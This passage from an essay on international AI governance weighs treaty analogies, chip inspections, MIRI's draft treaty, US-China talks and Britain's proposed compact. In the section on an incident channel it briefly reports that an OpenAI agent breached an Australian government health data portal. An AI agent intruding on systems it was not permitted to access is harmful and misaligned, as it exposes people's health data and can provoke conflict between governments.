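Each side wanted the other to restrain itself first. The United States and China could easily reach the same deadlock over AI. The leader will want to keep its lead until inspections work, and the follower will suspect that the inspections are meant to keep it behind.

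The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers. The other members promised not to build bombs and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty offered them civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa, however, dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

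The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit for this. American protection gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb, and bomb material is slow and expensive to make. Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while they were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. But this imperfect system is still much better than a world with 25 nuclear powers. Critics who cite the nuclear comparison to show that control fails usually have the Baruch Plan in mind, but the later treaty is better evidence of what a limited agreement can do.

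However, that treaty came 25 years after the first atomic bomb, and an AI agreement that took as long would be far too late.

### What inspectors could count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can do its job because a nuclear bomb requires material that is rare, hard to make and easy to weigh. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to find out within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

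Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, because few companies make them and a large training run needs thousands. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an agency modelled on the IAEA.

Chips are harder to supervise than plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, but better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model. A data centre can also switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day, so inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. If inspectors arrive after training has finished, the model may already be stored in another country.

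Some of the necessary tools exist in a basic form. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to disguise the work. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they can't show whether it is training a model or forecasting the climate. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults and offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. One proposal, not yet built, would put 10,000 tiny locks on a chip, each checking for a valid licence. The locks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

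Rival governments could begin by stationing inspectors at chip factories and the largest data centres, which would require no new technology. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Inspectors at chip factories and data centres would catch a secret project only if it got its chips from those factories or ran in those data centres, so the existing stock of chips would still be a problem.

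### The MIRI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published one of the most detailed treaty drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would track the chips and check what they were being used for. Members would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

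Companies already train models with far more computation than this limit allows. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about twenty times the limit, and training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but almost nobody could train a better one by using more computing power.

The registration rule is strict because the cap is low. At the training efficiency assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. They would draw only one or two megawatts, so inspectors looking for enormous data centres would miss them. Sixteen H100s would take about five years, so someone with a cluster just below the registration limit couldn't do much harm without linking it to many others.

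But sixteen H100s cost only about half a million dollars, at $30,000 each, so the rule would cover university departments, hospitals and medium-sized companies with no interest in superintelligence. A gaming computer would still be exempt, but Howard's fear of surveillance applies much more strongly to this rule than to a threshold of 10^26.

The ban on research is just as far-reaching, and without it the cap would soon stop limiting AI capabilities. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would achieve as much as one of about 1.7 × 10^26 today. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect that someone has thought of a better algorithm. In the United States, the research ban would also face a First Amendment challenge, probably a stronger one than a ban on publishing weights would.

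Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. Their treaty makes sense if racing is likely to end in human extinction, because the loss d in the game is then enormous and inspecting a few university computer rooms is a minor burden by comparison. A government that considers the risk remote would be giving up many useful models for very little. It might still accept a limit of 10^26 or more, which would apply to far fewer buildings.

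Some people would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give its owner control over everyone else. The threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive without requiring trust. But each government would have to know what its rival was building and judge correctly when to act, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

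### The American rejection

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point at the India summit in February 2026.

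At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not permit rules that destroyed AI's potential, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch.

These statements rule out international bodies with power over American companies, but not every agreement between governments. In Paris, Vance asked for international rules, as long as they encouraged AI instead of strangling it. This administration would clearly reject an inspection agency with authority over American data centres, but it might accept a deal with one other government.

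The rejection also weakens the rival-state argument when American officials make it. They can't fairly call global control impossible if their own refusal is one of the main reasons it doesn't exist. Another country's government can make the argument more honestly, because a global agreement on the most capable models would achieve little without the United States.

### States that fear exclusion

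Many governments object for a different reason. They think the countries with the best AI would write the rules to keep everyone else out. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five countries keep weapons that it forbade to others, and Indian officials came to call this "nuclear apartheid". A cap on training would similarly let American and Chinese companies keep the models they had already trained above the limit, while preventing a laboratory in Brazil or India from ever training one.

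Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, cites figures showing that China and the United States together have 49 of the world's cloud regions with AI chips, while all other countries combined have 52. His argument suggests that cheap access to foreign models wouldn't be enough to persuade poorer countries to accept a treaty. They would still send their data abroad and depend on a company that could change its terms, and they couldn't adapt the model to their own languages and laws.

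The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons. An AI treaty could offer computing power, or open weights for models that inspectors had judged safe. China would probably find this easier to offer than the United States would. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If the United States offers only restrictions, many countries will have little reason to sign.

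### Bostrom and the fear of a world police

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for much stronger global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, some people would have used such bombs, and no city would have been safe.

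Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that today's world would not survive drawing it. Governments can't watch everyone closely enough to stop a determined individual, and they can't reliably cooperate when each gains by acting alone. Survival could therefore require much better policing, much better global governance, or both. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers watch for forbidden activity.

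Critics of AI regulation find this alarming. Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it. But he thinks the case for such powers is stronger than most people would like if the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's two remedies, international governance and mass surveillance, apply to different dangers. Preventing a race between governments requires agreements between them and inspectors who can visit a few hundred large data centers. Making people wear cameras around their necks would help only if individuals could build a catastrophic weapon themselves. Nobody can train a frontier model at home today, so a treaty on the largest training runs doesn't need that kind of surveillance.

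This could change as training gets cheaper, because a treaty that keeps lowering its limit will eventually cover ordinary people's computers. Supporters of a treaty should decide in advance how low the limit may go, and rely on better defences once it reaches that point. They should also restrict what the inspecting body may do, and Buterin's proposal to approve all large AI machines or none would help with that.

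### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the people building the most capable models have asked for an alternative to racing. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Their main request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories worry about what will happen when companies under intense competitive pressure use AI to build better AI.

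The letter calls for developing ways to slow down, including technical ones, but not yet for slowing down. It therefore accepts that the rival-state argument holds now and proposes changing the conditions that make it true. In the game, better inspections raise v. A government could fund this research without trusting China, and would lose only the money if no treaty followed.

The letter is evidence against the claim that only outsiders ignorant of the industry want international control. However, the signatories' companies are still racing to develop AI, and some would gain from rules that held back competitors.

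### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

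An incident channel could be valuable even if the rivalry continues. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American laboratory's agents breached a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate.

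Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that the company hasn't reported. International cooperation therefore depends on the kind of domestic rule that people often oppose because of international competition.

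Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be good, but when asked what these might be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he told reporters at the White House that the two countries were "going to do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or dates.

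Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

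Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 one, but also much vaguer. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that a general approves a campaign and leaves the rest to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is worrying because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 that had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme.

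Meanwhile, the competition continues. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Experts don't expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Baruch faced the same difficulty, because the leading country was willing to discuss rules but its rival would not accept being behind.

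Still, the talks have already weakened the claim that rivals can't cooperate on AI at all. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges require little of either side and could change what each government believes about the danger, which matters a great deal in the game. But they don't reveal cheating, so they can't yet support an agreement that either side would be strongly tempted to break.

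### Britain's compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July, wants a wider agreement. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He cited a letter in which AISI considered this possible but was highly uncertain. AISI also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

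Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of major economies including the United States and China, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. His four principles, listed in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, are that humans should be able to intervene in AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess AI companies, and the public should benefit. AISI is to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December.

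None of these principles limits training or creates a world regulator, so the compact avoids most of the objections to MIRI's treaty, but it also leaves the race mostly as it is. Incident reports and outside assessments could give governments better information about one another's companies, but only if each company's own government enforced them.

The compact still needs support from Washington and Beijing. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami. Britain will probably avoid any major move there and begin private talks instead, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. In that report, a senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the plan as something like a coalition of the willing.

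Burnham has also decided to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a milder form of the rival-state argument and has the same weakness. If every government waits for the others, none will have the reporting rules or trained inspectors that an agreement would need. Britain could require its own companies to report serious incidents now, with little harm to their competitiveness, and then use the Manchester meeting to show other countries how the rule had worked.
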